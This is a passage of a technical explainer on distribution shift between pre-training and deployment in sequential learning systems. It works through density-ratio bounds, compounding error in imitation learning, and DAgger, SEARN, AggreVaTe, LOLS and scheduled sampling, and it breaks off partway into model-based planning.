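# Distribution shift between pre-training and deployment in sequential systems, and whether fine-tuning on the learner's own inputs repairs it

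## How a learned controller changes the inputs a pre-trained component receives

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Often the cause lies outside the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of population ageing, which slowly makes a hospital's patients differ from those in its records, whatever the hospital's software does. In a sequential system, where each output affects the next input, the system itself can also cause the shift. A learned component may do well on its test data and then fail because the rest of the system keeps sending it inputs that were rare in that data.

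The *component* is the learned part that engineers train first, usually on whatever data they can easily gather. It may be a dynamics model (which predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action), a classifier, a scorer or a next-word predictor. The *controller* is whatever determines the component's inputs once the system runs. It may be a planner, a selection policy or the component's own earlier outputs. A *policy* is any rule for choosing an action in a given situation. The *pre-training distribution* is the distribution of the component's inputs during its first training, and the *deployment distribution* is their distribution while the controller is running.

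The controller and the pre-trained component form a loop. The controller's action determines the component's next input, and the component's output informs the controller's next action. This repeats for T steps, the *horizon* of the run. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, called the controller and the process that generates the data "inextricably intertwined". As a result, nobody can sample the deployment distribution before there is a controller, and the controller depends on the component.

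### The loop in four kinds of system

The clearest example comes from robotics. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studies dynamics models, also called world models, which learn from recordings of expert behaviour to predict the next state. At deployment, a planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted end state is close to a goal. The search does not keep these actions similar to an expert's, so the model has to predict the results of actions that no expert would take.

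The pre-trained component can also be a classifier. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) reviews methods in which a policy decides case by case which features to acquire, as a doctor orders tests, and a classifier predicts from the features acquired so far. The classifier is commonly trained beforehand on complete records with features hidden at random. *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?* (2026) follows this approach, hiding between 0 and 90% of the features in ordinary tabular data during training and then using the same classifier unchanged for every acquisition policy and budget. The policies do not choose features at random, so the combinations of features the classifier receives can differ in distribution from those it was trained on.

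A reward model also affects the inputs it later receives, but more slowly, through training updates to a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the language model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model (the policy) towards responses with high predicted reward. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) defines the reward model's pre-training distribution as the labelled prompts combined with responses from an earlier policy or a mixture of earlier policies. The deployment distribution combines the prompts in use with responses from the current policy, so it changes with each policy update.

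When a language model reads its own text, the same network is both the component and the controller. During training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) after a passage that somebody else wrote, but at deployment the passage consists increasingly of its own output. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*.

### A worked example and the density ratio

Suppose a component errs on 0.5% of common inputs, which make up 98% of its pre-training data, and on 30% of rare inputs, which make up the other 2%. Its average error is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.1%. If a controller then causes half of the component's inputs to be of the rare kind, the unchanged component's average error rises to 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 30%, or about 15%.

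This is *covariate shift*: the frequencies of the inputs change while the correct output for each input stays the same. The *density ratio* measures it. For any input, the ratio is its frequency at deployment divided by its frequency in pre-training, so the rare inputs here have a ratio of 0.5/0.02 = 25 and the common ones a ratio of about 0.51. Write p(x) for the pre-training frequency of input x, q(x) for its deployment frequency and e(x) for the component's error on it. Then

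average error at deployment = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) e(x) ≤ max[q(x)/p(x)] × Σ p(x) e(x).

The last sum is the average error in pre-training, so average error can grow by at most a factor of the largest density ratio. In the example, this bound is 25 × 1.1%, or about 27%, while the actual error is 15%. The error would reach the bound only if all the component's mistakes were on the rare inputs.

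The maximum density ratio is a crude measure, since a single very rare input can make it enormous. Tang and colleagues instead use the root mean square of the ratio over the pre-training distribution, and multiply this coefficient by the root mean square error over the same distribution. If the example's 0.5% and 30% are the amounts by which a reward model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is too high for common and for rare responses, the coefficient is about 3.57 and the root mean square error is about 0.043. The bound is then 0.153, almost exactly the true value of 0.1525. It is this tight because the density ratio, which measures how much more often an input occurs under the controller than in pre-training, is nearly proportional to the component's error on that input.

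A large density ratio does not by itself mean a large error. If pre-training hides each of twenty medical tests independently with probability 1/2, any given set of exactly five visible tests appears about once in a million examples (2²⁰). A policy that always orders those five tests gives that input pattern a density ratio of about a million. This shift does not reduce the accuracy of a classifier that has learned the right rule for every subset, but it may greatly reduce the accuracy of one that has spread its limited capacity over a million subsets.

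If an input never occurred in pre-training, its density ratio is infinite and the bound is vacuous. *Importance weighting*, the classical correction for covariate shift, also fails for such inputs, because it weights each training example by its density ratio (*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, 2026) and there is no example to weight. Full coverage still leaves what *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes as a chicken-or-egg problem. Computing the weights requires samples from the deployment distribution, which depends on the policy being trained.

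### Three causes of the shift

A system can drift into unusual inputs even when nothing in it aims at them. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car trained by *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised training on an expert's trajectories only. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, and the learner comes to rely on it. If the car brakes by mistake, that action becomes the input for the next decision, and the car brakes again. The training data contain no example of an expert recovering from a needless stop. In the worst case, the total error of such a learner grows with the square of the horizon. Planners can get stuck in a similar way. *Stuck in Place* (2026) describes a system that stays where it is because a model error combines with a planner that starts each search from its last plan.

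Drift of this kind should do more damage in longer runs. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed three sizes of the Qwen3 language model below three bits per weight, at two precisions, and retrained each one to match a full-precision teacher on fixed texts. On short question answering, where the model only scores the options and generates nothing, the compressed models kept 86% of full-precision performance on average. They kept 56% and 59% on two benchmarks with answers of about 130 tokens, 27% on one with answers of about 410, and 16% on one with answers of about 3,200. The longer benchmarks are also harder, so these averages don't separate the effect of drift from that of difficulty. The smallest model's answers to competition mathematics problems are stronger evidence. They ended at about the same rate as the full-precision model's for the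 first few dozen tokens, and then the rates diverged. Of the compressed model's answers, 95% reached the length limit, against 27% for the original, and 70% ended in repeated phrases, against 12%.

A controller that optimises against the component produces a different sort of shift, because its search favours inputs whose value the component overestimates. If a scorer's errors average zero with a standard deviation of one, and a planner draws 100 equally good plans and keeps the one with the highest score, that plan will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it can occur even with a model that is highly accurate on its training data. More data does not always fix the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026)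 constructs a case in which the analyst fits a straight line to unlimited data, spread evenly over treatments from 0 to 1. The line is accurate on average, but its highest prediction falls at the end of the range, where it is much less accurate.

Picking the best of N candidates drawn from the pre-training distribution can raise the density ratio to at most N, but other searches have no such limit. Agrawal and colleagues took the true distance to the goal when a simulator executed a plan and subtracted the distance a world model had predicted. On 50 unseen trajectories in a maze task, planning by gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted distance without a matching fall in the true distance, so the gap widened as the search continued. A sampling-based planner using the same kind of model left practically no gap. The size of the problem therefore depends on the combination of component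 and controller, and testing the component alone will not reveal it.

Ross and Bagnell explain that, for controllers in general, a model may badly underestimate the cost of states where it has little data, and a policy that minimises predicted cost then steers towards those states. The same argument applies to reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that optimising the language model can put weight on responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, and a reward model that is accurate on the original data may not be accurate on those responses.

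However, some failures that look like exploitation have a simpler explanation. In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot try nine actions from the same state in an object-pushing task and compared the world model's predictions with the outcomes. Between 43% and 79% of the squared error, depending on the object's shape, was an offset common to all the actions. A shared offset doesn't in itself favour any action, but it makes the planner miss the goal, because the planner stops when the predicted state matches the goal and the true state is then off by the offset. The offset appeared even with a shape from the training data.

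The remaining cause is usually called *concept shift*: acting on the component's output can change the relationship between an input and the correct answer. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that introducing a predictor can cause concept shift without any covariate shift. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction", in a 2020 paper of that title, for the wider phenomenon in which the deployed model determines its own data distribution. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two hospital systems. A triage tool may cause covariate shift by altering which patients arrive and when, though the same symptoms still indicate the same illness. A model that predicts readmission may cause concept shift by prompting a follow-up visit that prevents the readmission, so the same patient record leads to a different outcome.

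van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work through a nastier case. A cancer centre that used to give everyone palliative radiotherapy decides to reserve it for patients with the best predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for fast-growing tumours, so those patients lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited now die sooner, and the model separates long from short survivors even better than before. The mix of patients has not changed, so every density ratio equals 1 and the bound above sees no problem. Retraining on the new records would only teach the model the shorter survival that its own use had caused.

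Most of the systems above fall into the safer case, where the controller changes the inputs but not the correct answers for them. An unusual action does not change the laws of physics, and Aronsson and colleagues point out that acquiring a feature reveals something about a case without changing it, although a selector's choices can leak the label. The remedies below assume that the correct answers do not change.

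### The remedies and what they need

*Fine-tuning on on-policy data* means training the component further on data gathered while the current learned system is in control. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the planner's real trajectories, including failures, are added to the training data before the world model and then the planner are retrained. *Mixing roll-in policies* means varying the policy that acts up to the point where a training example begins. This roll-in policy determines which inputs enter training, and a roll-out policy then finishes the sequence to show how good a choice was. In *relabelling*, an expert, which may be a person, a planner, a simulator or a stronger model, provides the correct output for an input the learner reached. The standard algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), repeats this while keeping all earlier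 data, and under suitable conditions its error grows only linearly with the horizon. *Broadening the pre-training data* is meant to cover the controller's inputs in advance, for example by hiding features at random or perturbing recorded states and actions.

Another option is to restrain the controller. *Stuck in Place* lists short simulated rollouts and models that track their own uncertainty among the established defences. Training a language model against a reward model commonly includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) trains the set of actions a planner chooses from to match the data. It bounds the model's error on the planner's first candidates by the training error plus a penalty that vanishes when the candidates and the training data have the same distribution. The bound no longer directly applies once the planner starts refining its search.

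Any remedy that retrains the component needs data that match the inputs it will receive, and those inputs can change with the controller. The 50–50 split in the worked example was one controller's response to one set of errors, and a controller optimised against the repaired component may produce different inputs. Even data from the running system can be unsuitable. When Niu and colleagues carried a fixed correction over from one episode to the next, the squared size of the shared offset nearly doubled relative to the uncorrected model, because two episodes rarely visit the same states.

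Fine-tuning on the learner's own inputs also requires correct labels for those inputs. A robot that executes an action gets the label by observing what happens next, but a plan that exists only inside the model has no label until a simulator or a real machine runs it. Labels from human experts can be hard to collect. Spencer and colleagues note that a person would have to supply rapid steering commands without the car responding to them. Perturbing existing data avoids the need for an expert but makes the labels somewhat less accurate, since the adversarial training of Agrawal and colleagues pairs a slightly altered state and action with the outcome of the unaltered ones. With language models, the teacher may also be unreliable on the student's inputs. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes a two-sided shift: training passages need to resemble the student's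 own writing to be relevant, but they also need to stay close to text the teacher handles well for the teaching to be reliable.

Last, the model must be able to fit the data it is trained on. If its model class contains the true function (the *realisable* case), enough varied data can remove the errors on all inputs. If it does not (the model is *misspecified*), some errors will remain, and training can only change which inputs they affect. Suppose fine-tuning in the worked example cuts the error on rare inputs from 30% to 5% but raises it on common inputs from 0.5% to 2%. With the same controller, the running system's error falls from about 15% to 3.5%, while the component's error on its original test data rises from 1.1% to 2.1%.

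## Theory: what mixing roll-in policies and relabelling guarantee

Most of the theory behind mixing roll-in policies and relabelling comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. Here the policy is both the component and the controller, because each of its actions affects the next state it must act in.

### The compounding-error bound

Suppose behaviour cloning yields a policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the policy would make about Tε of them in a run of T steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when they do, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of T.

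The derivation is short. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε₁, ε₂, … , ε_T be the policy's error rates at each step on the expert's states. Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would have done, so it sees only states that the expert would have seen. A first mistake at step t can spoil that step and every later one, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Therefore

extra cost ≤ Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε,

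where ε is the average of the error rates. The extra cost also cannot exceed T, the length of the run.

In a task where one mistake takes the policy off the expert's path for good, every step after the first mistake is wrong. With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance that step t is wrong is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Over 100 steps, the expected number of wrong steps is about 37, compared with 1 if the policy could correct each mistake immediately. The T²ε bound is 100 here, which is uninformative because a run of 100 steps can't have more than 100 wrong steps. The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.01%, the expected number of wrong steps is about 0.5 in a run of 100 and about 2 in a run of 200, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it.

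*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake. This can happen even in simple sequence labelling. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, cite a result by Matti Kääriäinen about a predictor of binary labels that receives the correct previous label during training and its own previous prediction in use. One case that fits his formula is a sequence in which every label repeats the one before, with a predictor that copies its input wrongly with probability ε. One wrong copy makes all later labels wrong, until another wrong copy happens to flip them back. The expected number of mistakes is

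T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2,

or about 29 for ε = 1% and T = 100. In very long sequences it approaches half of all labels, however small ε is.

These cases prove that no tighter bound holds in general, but they don't show that quadratic growth is typical. The bound takes the error rate as given, regardless of how much data the learner needed to reach it. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst case, one expert trajectory is enough to learn a perfect policy. Later work has found other conditions under which behaviour cloning avoids quadratic growth.

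The growth can also be faster than quadratic. The derivation assumes that the policy copies the expert exactly until its first mistake, which is reasonable for a choice between a few buttons but not for a steering angle, where the policy is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which the loss from an early error grows by a factor of 17/16 per step, or about 380 over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) relates this exponential growth to stability in control theory, meaning how sensitive a system is to small disturbances of its state or input.

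### When accuracy on the learner's own states is enough

If the policy is accurate on the states that it reaches itself, a better bound applies. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove it by comparing a series of hybrid runs. In each run, the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. With t = 0 the run is entirely the expert's, and with t = T it is entirely the learner's. Moving the handover one step later changes a single decision, which matters only if the learner disagrees with the expert there. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert acts from then on. Adding up the T changes gives

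cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε,

where ε is now the learner's average error on its own states.

u measures how recoverable mistakes are. With ε = 1% and T = 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 1 if a mistake costs one step, and 5 if the expert needs five steps to recover. If even the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. For example, a learner that never saw a recovery will not return to the expert's path after drifting to the edge of the road or driving over a cliff, but it can learn to recover from the drift. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that querying an expert cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case.

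The states a learner visits depend on its policy, so it can't collect its own training states until it has a policy to run. Ross and Bagnell's forward training gets around this by training a separate policy for each step. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes how this would work for a driving game. The first policy learns from the teacher's initial steering decisions. It then drives for one step before the teacher takes over, and the teacher's decisions at step two become the training data for the second policy. Every policy therefore trains on the distribution of inputs it will receive in use, and later policies can learn to recover from the mistakes of earlier ones. But a drive of a thousand steps needs a thousand policies, so other algorithms try to get the same benefit from a single policy.

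### SEARN: replacing the expert gradually

SEARN, the algorithm of Daumé and colleagues, builds a complex output one decision at a time, such as by labelling the words of a sentence from left to right. It begins with a policy that can read the correct answers in the training data. In each round, it runs the current policy on the training examples. At each state it reaches, it tries every possible action, lets the current policy finish the output and measures the loss. An action's cost is its loss minus the loss of the best action. SEARN trains a new classifier to choose low-cost actions and mixes it with the old policy. At each decision, the mixture uses the new classifier with a small probability β and the old policy otherwise. After the last round, SEARN removes the initial policy because it depends on answers that are unavailable in use.

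The weight β has to be small because a large change in the policy would change the states it reaches, and the costs the classifier learned would no longer apply. In an output with T decisions, the new classifier acts exactly once with probability roughly Tβ, and its measured cost is correct in that case. It acts twice or more with probability at most about T²β²/2, and the proof uses the worst possible loss for that case. With β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, the final policy's loss exceeds the initial policy's by at most 2T ln T times the classifiers' average cost, plus a term that shrinks as T grows. This bound is nearly linear in T, but reaching it for T = 100 would take about nine million rounds. Daumé and colleagues consider these values pessimistic and choose β on held-out data instead.

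Ross and Bagnell's SMILe uses a similar mixture, and its number of rounds grows roughly as T². Ross and colleagues object that the resulting policy is random and can be unstable, because some policies in the mixture are worse than others.

### DAgger and the no-regret argument

DAgger keeps all the data and trains one policy on it, so it doesn't need a mixture of policies. The first policy learns from the expert's trajectories. In each later round, DAgger runs the current policy, has the expert relabel the states it reached, and retrains on all the data collected so far. At the end, it returns the policy that does best in validation.

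The expert can also take some of the actions while DAgger collects data. In round i, the roll-in policy uses the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's otherwise, but the expert labels every state. Early policies make many mistakes and may reach states that a better policy would never see, so some help from the expert can make the data more relevant. The guarantee requires only that the average of the βᵢ tends to zero. One common choice is βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ for some p below 1. The simplest is to let the expert take every action in the first round and none after that.

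The proof treats training as a repeated game, a standard device in *online learning*. In round i, the learner commits to a policy πᵢ, and the loss ℓᵢ(π) of any policy π is then its average error on the states that πᵢ reached. A *no-regret* method is one whose average loss over N rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight:

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) + γ, where γ tends to 0 as N grows.

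ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is the error of policy πᵢ on its own states, so the left side is the average of the quantity that the uTε bound uses. The minimum on the right, which Ross and colleagues write as ε_N, is the lowest error any single policy in the class can achieve on the aggregate data. At least one of the N policies does no worse than their average, so its error on its own states is at most ε_N + γ.

The last step is to show that DAgger is a no-regret method. In each round it chooses the policy that best fits all earlier rounds, a strategy known as "follow the leader". When the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere at some minimum rate, adding one more round of data to a large collection moves the best policy only slightly. The regret γ then falls roughly as 1/N. Letting the expert act with probability βᵢ changes the distribution of states by at most 2Tβᵢ, which becomes negligible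 as βᵢ decays. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger therefore produces a policy whose cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε_N plus a constant.

This version of the proof assumes unlimited data in each round. With only a few trajectories per round, the number of rounds required by the basic analysis grows as T², although Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis to reduce this to nearly linear growth.

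The guarantee applies to the best policy of the sequence, or to a policy that picks one of the N at random at the start of each run, but not necessarily to the last policy. Twenty policies can average 1% error even if the last has 20% error, provided the other nineteen make no mistakes. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) extends this type of guarantee to the last policy when the distribution of visited states stabilizes over the rounds. Bagnell says that in practice the last policy is usually the simplest choice and good enough.

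The guarantee also depends on ε_N being small. A policy class that can copy the expert on the expert's own states may fail to copy it on the aggregate data, which include states that bad policies reached. Bagnell writes that either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard or one of the policies will imitate the expert well over the whole run. He adds that the formal results cover only settings with known no-regret algorithms, such as linear predictors and kernel machines. Deep networks don't have strongly convex losses, so for them the proof explains why DAgger might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

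Finally, the expert must be able to label any state the learner reaches. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) separates imitation algorithms by the access they need. Some use only recorded data, and their errors can compound quadratically. Others let the learner act in the environment and compare its trajectories with the expert's, without new labels. DAgger needs both the environment and an expert available during training. A dynamics model needs no such expert, because the environment supplies its labels.

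### The original DAgger experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task, using linear models for all three. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated how to steer around a track floating in space, and the learner chose a steering angle five times a second from a 25 × 19 pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Extra laps did not help behaviour cloning, because they were all similar and contained few recoveries. According to Bagnell, behaviour cloning failed three or four times per lap. SMILe still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

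In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner with access to the game's internal state. The learner saw only features of the screen and chose which of four buttons to press. Behaviour cloning again stopped improving as the expert data grew. Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its data never included Mario standing right next to one. With the iterative methods, the learner reached that situation in training and learned to get out of it.

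The roll-in policy also affected the results in this experiment. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, Mario travelled 2,980 units on average when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when its share of the actions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert's help, the early data contained too many examples of Mario stuck in one place. Occasional expert actions freed him, so the data included both the obstacle and what came after. But too much help slowed learning. When the expert's share fell by only 10% per round, performance was still improving after 20 rounds.

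The gains were smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner read about 6,600 words one character at a time. A model that treated each character separately got 82% right. Giving it the correct previous character in training, and its own prediction in testing, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger reached 85.5%. SEARN with β = 1, which replaces the old policy in each round, did about as well as DAgger here but was unstable in Mario. Ross and colleagues explain that the learner's earlier output is only a small part of its input in this task. Most of the input is the image of the next character, which the learner's predictions don't affect.

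### AggreVaTe: labels that include the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts all disagreements with the expert equally. Suppose it is selecting between two policies using the aggregate data. One disagrees with the expert in 2% of states, at a cost of 1 each time, and the other in 0.5% of states, at a cost of 50. DAgger selects the second because it disagrees less often, although its mistakes add an average of 0.25 to the cost of each step, compared with 0.02 for the first. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a road beside a cliff. If the expert would keep going straight after leaving the road, a learner that drives off the cliff can imitate the expert very easily from then on.

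Their algorithm AggreVaTe labels each example with a *cost-to-go* instead of the correct action. The cost-to-go is the total cost from a given action to the end of the run. To measure it, the learner controls the system until a random step and takes an exploratory action, and then the expert takes over until the end. AggreVaTe adds the example to all earlier ones and trains the next policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. It therefore combines a learned roll-in with an expert roll-out.

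The extra cost relative to the expert is then at most T times the sum of the average online regret, which tends to zero, and the smallest average excess cost-to-go that any policy in the class can achieve on the aggregate data. The factor u disappears because the labels already include how much each mistake adds to the total cost. A limited policy can therefore make its unavoidable errors where they add little. The drawback is that a full run yields a label for only one action at one step, while DAgger gets a label at every step.

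An expert roll-out can also mislead, because it shows what the expert would achieve after an action, which the learner may not be able to match. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the short road without trouble, so its cost-to-go is lower there. If no policy in the class can stay on that road, AggreVaTe will still learn a policy that takes it and eventually falls off, even though other policies in the class could reach the goal by the safe road.

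### LOLS and the choice of roll-in and roll-out

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem with LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search). It calls the expert the *reference* policy, since it may be poor. LOLS always rolls in with the learned policy. At each state it tries every action, then completes each attempt using the reference policy with probability β and the learned policy otherwise. The cost of each action therefore reflects both how well the reference policy would do after it and how well the learner would do.

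They also analysed the other combinations of roll-in and roll-out, and tested them on dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words. In the table, a combination is *inconsistent* if a policy can do as well as possible on the training examples and still perform badly in use. A policy is *locally optimal* if no change to a single decision would improve it. The last three columns show the percentage of words that the parser linked to the correct parent, for each of three reference policies.

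| Roll-in | Roll-out | Theoretical result | Optimal reference | Suboptimal reference | Bad reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | Inconsistent | 87.2 | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| Reference | Mixed | Inconsistent | 89.7 | 87.2 | 65.4 |
| Reference | Learned | Inconsistent | 88.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| Learned | Reference | Consistent, but not locally optimal if the reference is poor | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
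| Learned | Mixed (LOLS) | Consistent and locally optimal, in a combined guarantee | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learned | Learned | Amounts to reinforcement learning | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

A small example shows why reference roll-ins are inconsistent. From the start state, actions a and b lead to different states, and the reference makes a good move from either one. The reference always takes a. With reference roll-outs, both actions look equally good, so the learner may choose b. But the training data has no examples from the state after b, so the learner has to guess there. Changing the roll-out doesn't fix this, because the learner still gets no labels for that state. If the learner rolls in with its own policy, it reaches that state and learns the right move.

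Reference roll-outs have the same weakness here as in the example of the road with cliffs. Chang and colleagues construct a case in which two states require different moves but look identical to the learner, while the reference can tell them apart. Reference roll-outs slightly favour the branch containing these states, although the learner would do far better on the other branch. Learned roll-outs would reveal this, but a learner that uses only these gets no information from the reference and has to discover good completions by itself, as in reinforcement learning.

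The guarantee for LOLS bounds a weighted sum of two gaps: how much worse the learned policy is than the reference, and how much one-step changes could improve the learned policy. If the reference is very poor, the first gap can be negative and the second can remain large, but the learned policy is then already much better than the reference. The bound doesn't always shrink to zero, even with an unrestricted policy class. The number of updates needed to reach a locally optimal policy by changing one decision at a time can also grow exponentially with T.

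The parsing results mostly agree with the theory. With an optimal reference, the two best combinations differ by only 0.2 points, which is probably noise, since the scores in the last row vary by 0.7 points even though that combination never uses the reference. With a bad reference, mixed roll-outs beat reference roll-outs by 13.6 points. But the roll-in does not always matter. When Chang and colleagues labelled words with parts of speech using reference roll-outs, accuracy was 95.58% with a reference roll-in and 95.61% with a learned one. Mixed roll-outs reduced accuracy to about 94.1% with either roll-in.

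### Scheduled sampling and wrong labels

These algorithms obtain a new label for every state that the learner reaches. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) introduces *scheduled sampling*, which changes the inputs but not the labels. The method trains a network to predict the next token of a sequence. Before each prediction, a biased coin toss decides whether the network sees the true previous token or one that it generated itself. The probability of the true token, here also written ε, starts near 1 and falls during training. The target at each position is always the token from the original sequence.

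This can make the label wrong. Suppose the original caption is "two dogs play in the snow" and the network generates "small" as its second word. A sensible third word would be "dogs", but the target at that position is still "play", so the network learns to write "two small play". Scheduled sampling mixes roll-in policies as DAgger does, but does not relabel the targets.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that the method can converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. His argument uses sequences of two tokens, x₁ and x₂. Let P be the true distribution and Q the model's, and let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are equal. If the network sees the true first token with probability ε, the training objective is

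KL[P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)] + ε E_{z∼P} KL[P(x₂ | x₁ = z) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁ = z)] + (1 − ε) E_{z∼Q} KL[P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂ | x₁ = z)].

The last term causes the problem because the model generated z without seeing the true first token, while the target x₂ still comes from the original sequence. The target is therefore independent of z, and the best prediction is P(x₂), the overall frequency of second tokens.

For example, let half of all sequences be "New York" and half "Los Angeles". When the model generates "New" itself, the original sequence is equally likely to be either one, so the target is "York" half the time and "Angeles" the other half. If training always uses the model's own first token, the optimal model ignores that token and gives each second token a probability of 1/2. Half of its outputs are then "New Angeles" or "Los York". If training uses the true first token half the time, the optimal probability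 of "York" after "New" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and a quarter of the outputs are still wrong. Training only on true first tokens would give the correct pairs every time.

*Dynamic targets*, which depend on what the model has generated so far, fix this problem. They replace P(x₂) in the last term of the objective with P(x₂ | x₁ = z). Setting Q equal to P then makes all three terms zero, so the true distribution is an optimum for every value of ε. In the example, the target after the model's own "New" is always "York". The model can train on its own tokens without learning to ignore them, because someone has supplied the right continuation for each one.

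In practice, scheduled sampling still improved results. On a set of 5,000 images, Bengio and colleagues raised a captioning model's BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. The method also contributed to their winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Part of the gain may come from robustness to noise, since replacing tokens with random words instead of the model's own raised the score to 29.2. When the model always trained on its own tokens, the score fell to 11.2. That fits Huszár's analysis, but Bengio and colleagues attribute it to the model producing nonsense at the start of training, which makes learning difficult. Huszár suggests that the successful runs may have stopped before reaching the flawed optimum.

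Huszár's objection is weaker when the input almost determines the output, as in parsing, where most sentences have only one correct tree. Knowing the sentence, a perfect model could predict each token of the tree without looking at the previous ones, so learning to ignore them would do less harm. Bengio and colleagues also tested parsing, and scheduled sampling raised the F1 score from 86.54 to 88.08. But training only on the model's own tokens failed here too, often producing invalid trees. The difficulty of early training therefore explains that failure better than the inconsistency Huszár found.

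Fixed targets are correct whenever the right output at a position does not depend on earlier outputs. In handwriting recognition, the third letter of a word is the same even if the learner misread the second, so DAgger can take its labels from the original data. In a caption or a translation, the best next word depends on what the model has already written, and the original text does not show how to continue a prefix that its author never wrote. Parsing researchers had already developed *dynamic oracles*, which compute the best action after the parser's own mistakes. For open-ended text, a person or a stronger model has to judge how to continue.

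## Theory: a pre-trained dynamics model used by a planner

When a planner uses a learned dynamics model, the model is separate from the controller. Ross and Bagnell analysed this arrangement in 2012. In their setting, engineers know the cost of every state and action but must learn the dynamics from data, a task control theorists call *system identification*. The aim is a policy with a low total cost, where a cost t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The discount γ is below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) gives an effective horizon of 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

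### The bound for a model trained once

Ross and Bagnell's *batch* procedure is plain pre-training. It samples state-action pairs from a fixed *exploration distribution*, such as an expert's flights, and records the state that follows each pair. It then fits the best model in some class, and a planner uses it to compute a policy. The bound compares this policy with any other policy, typically the expert's or a near-optimal one.

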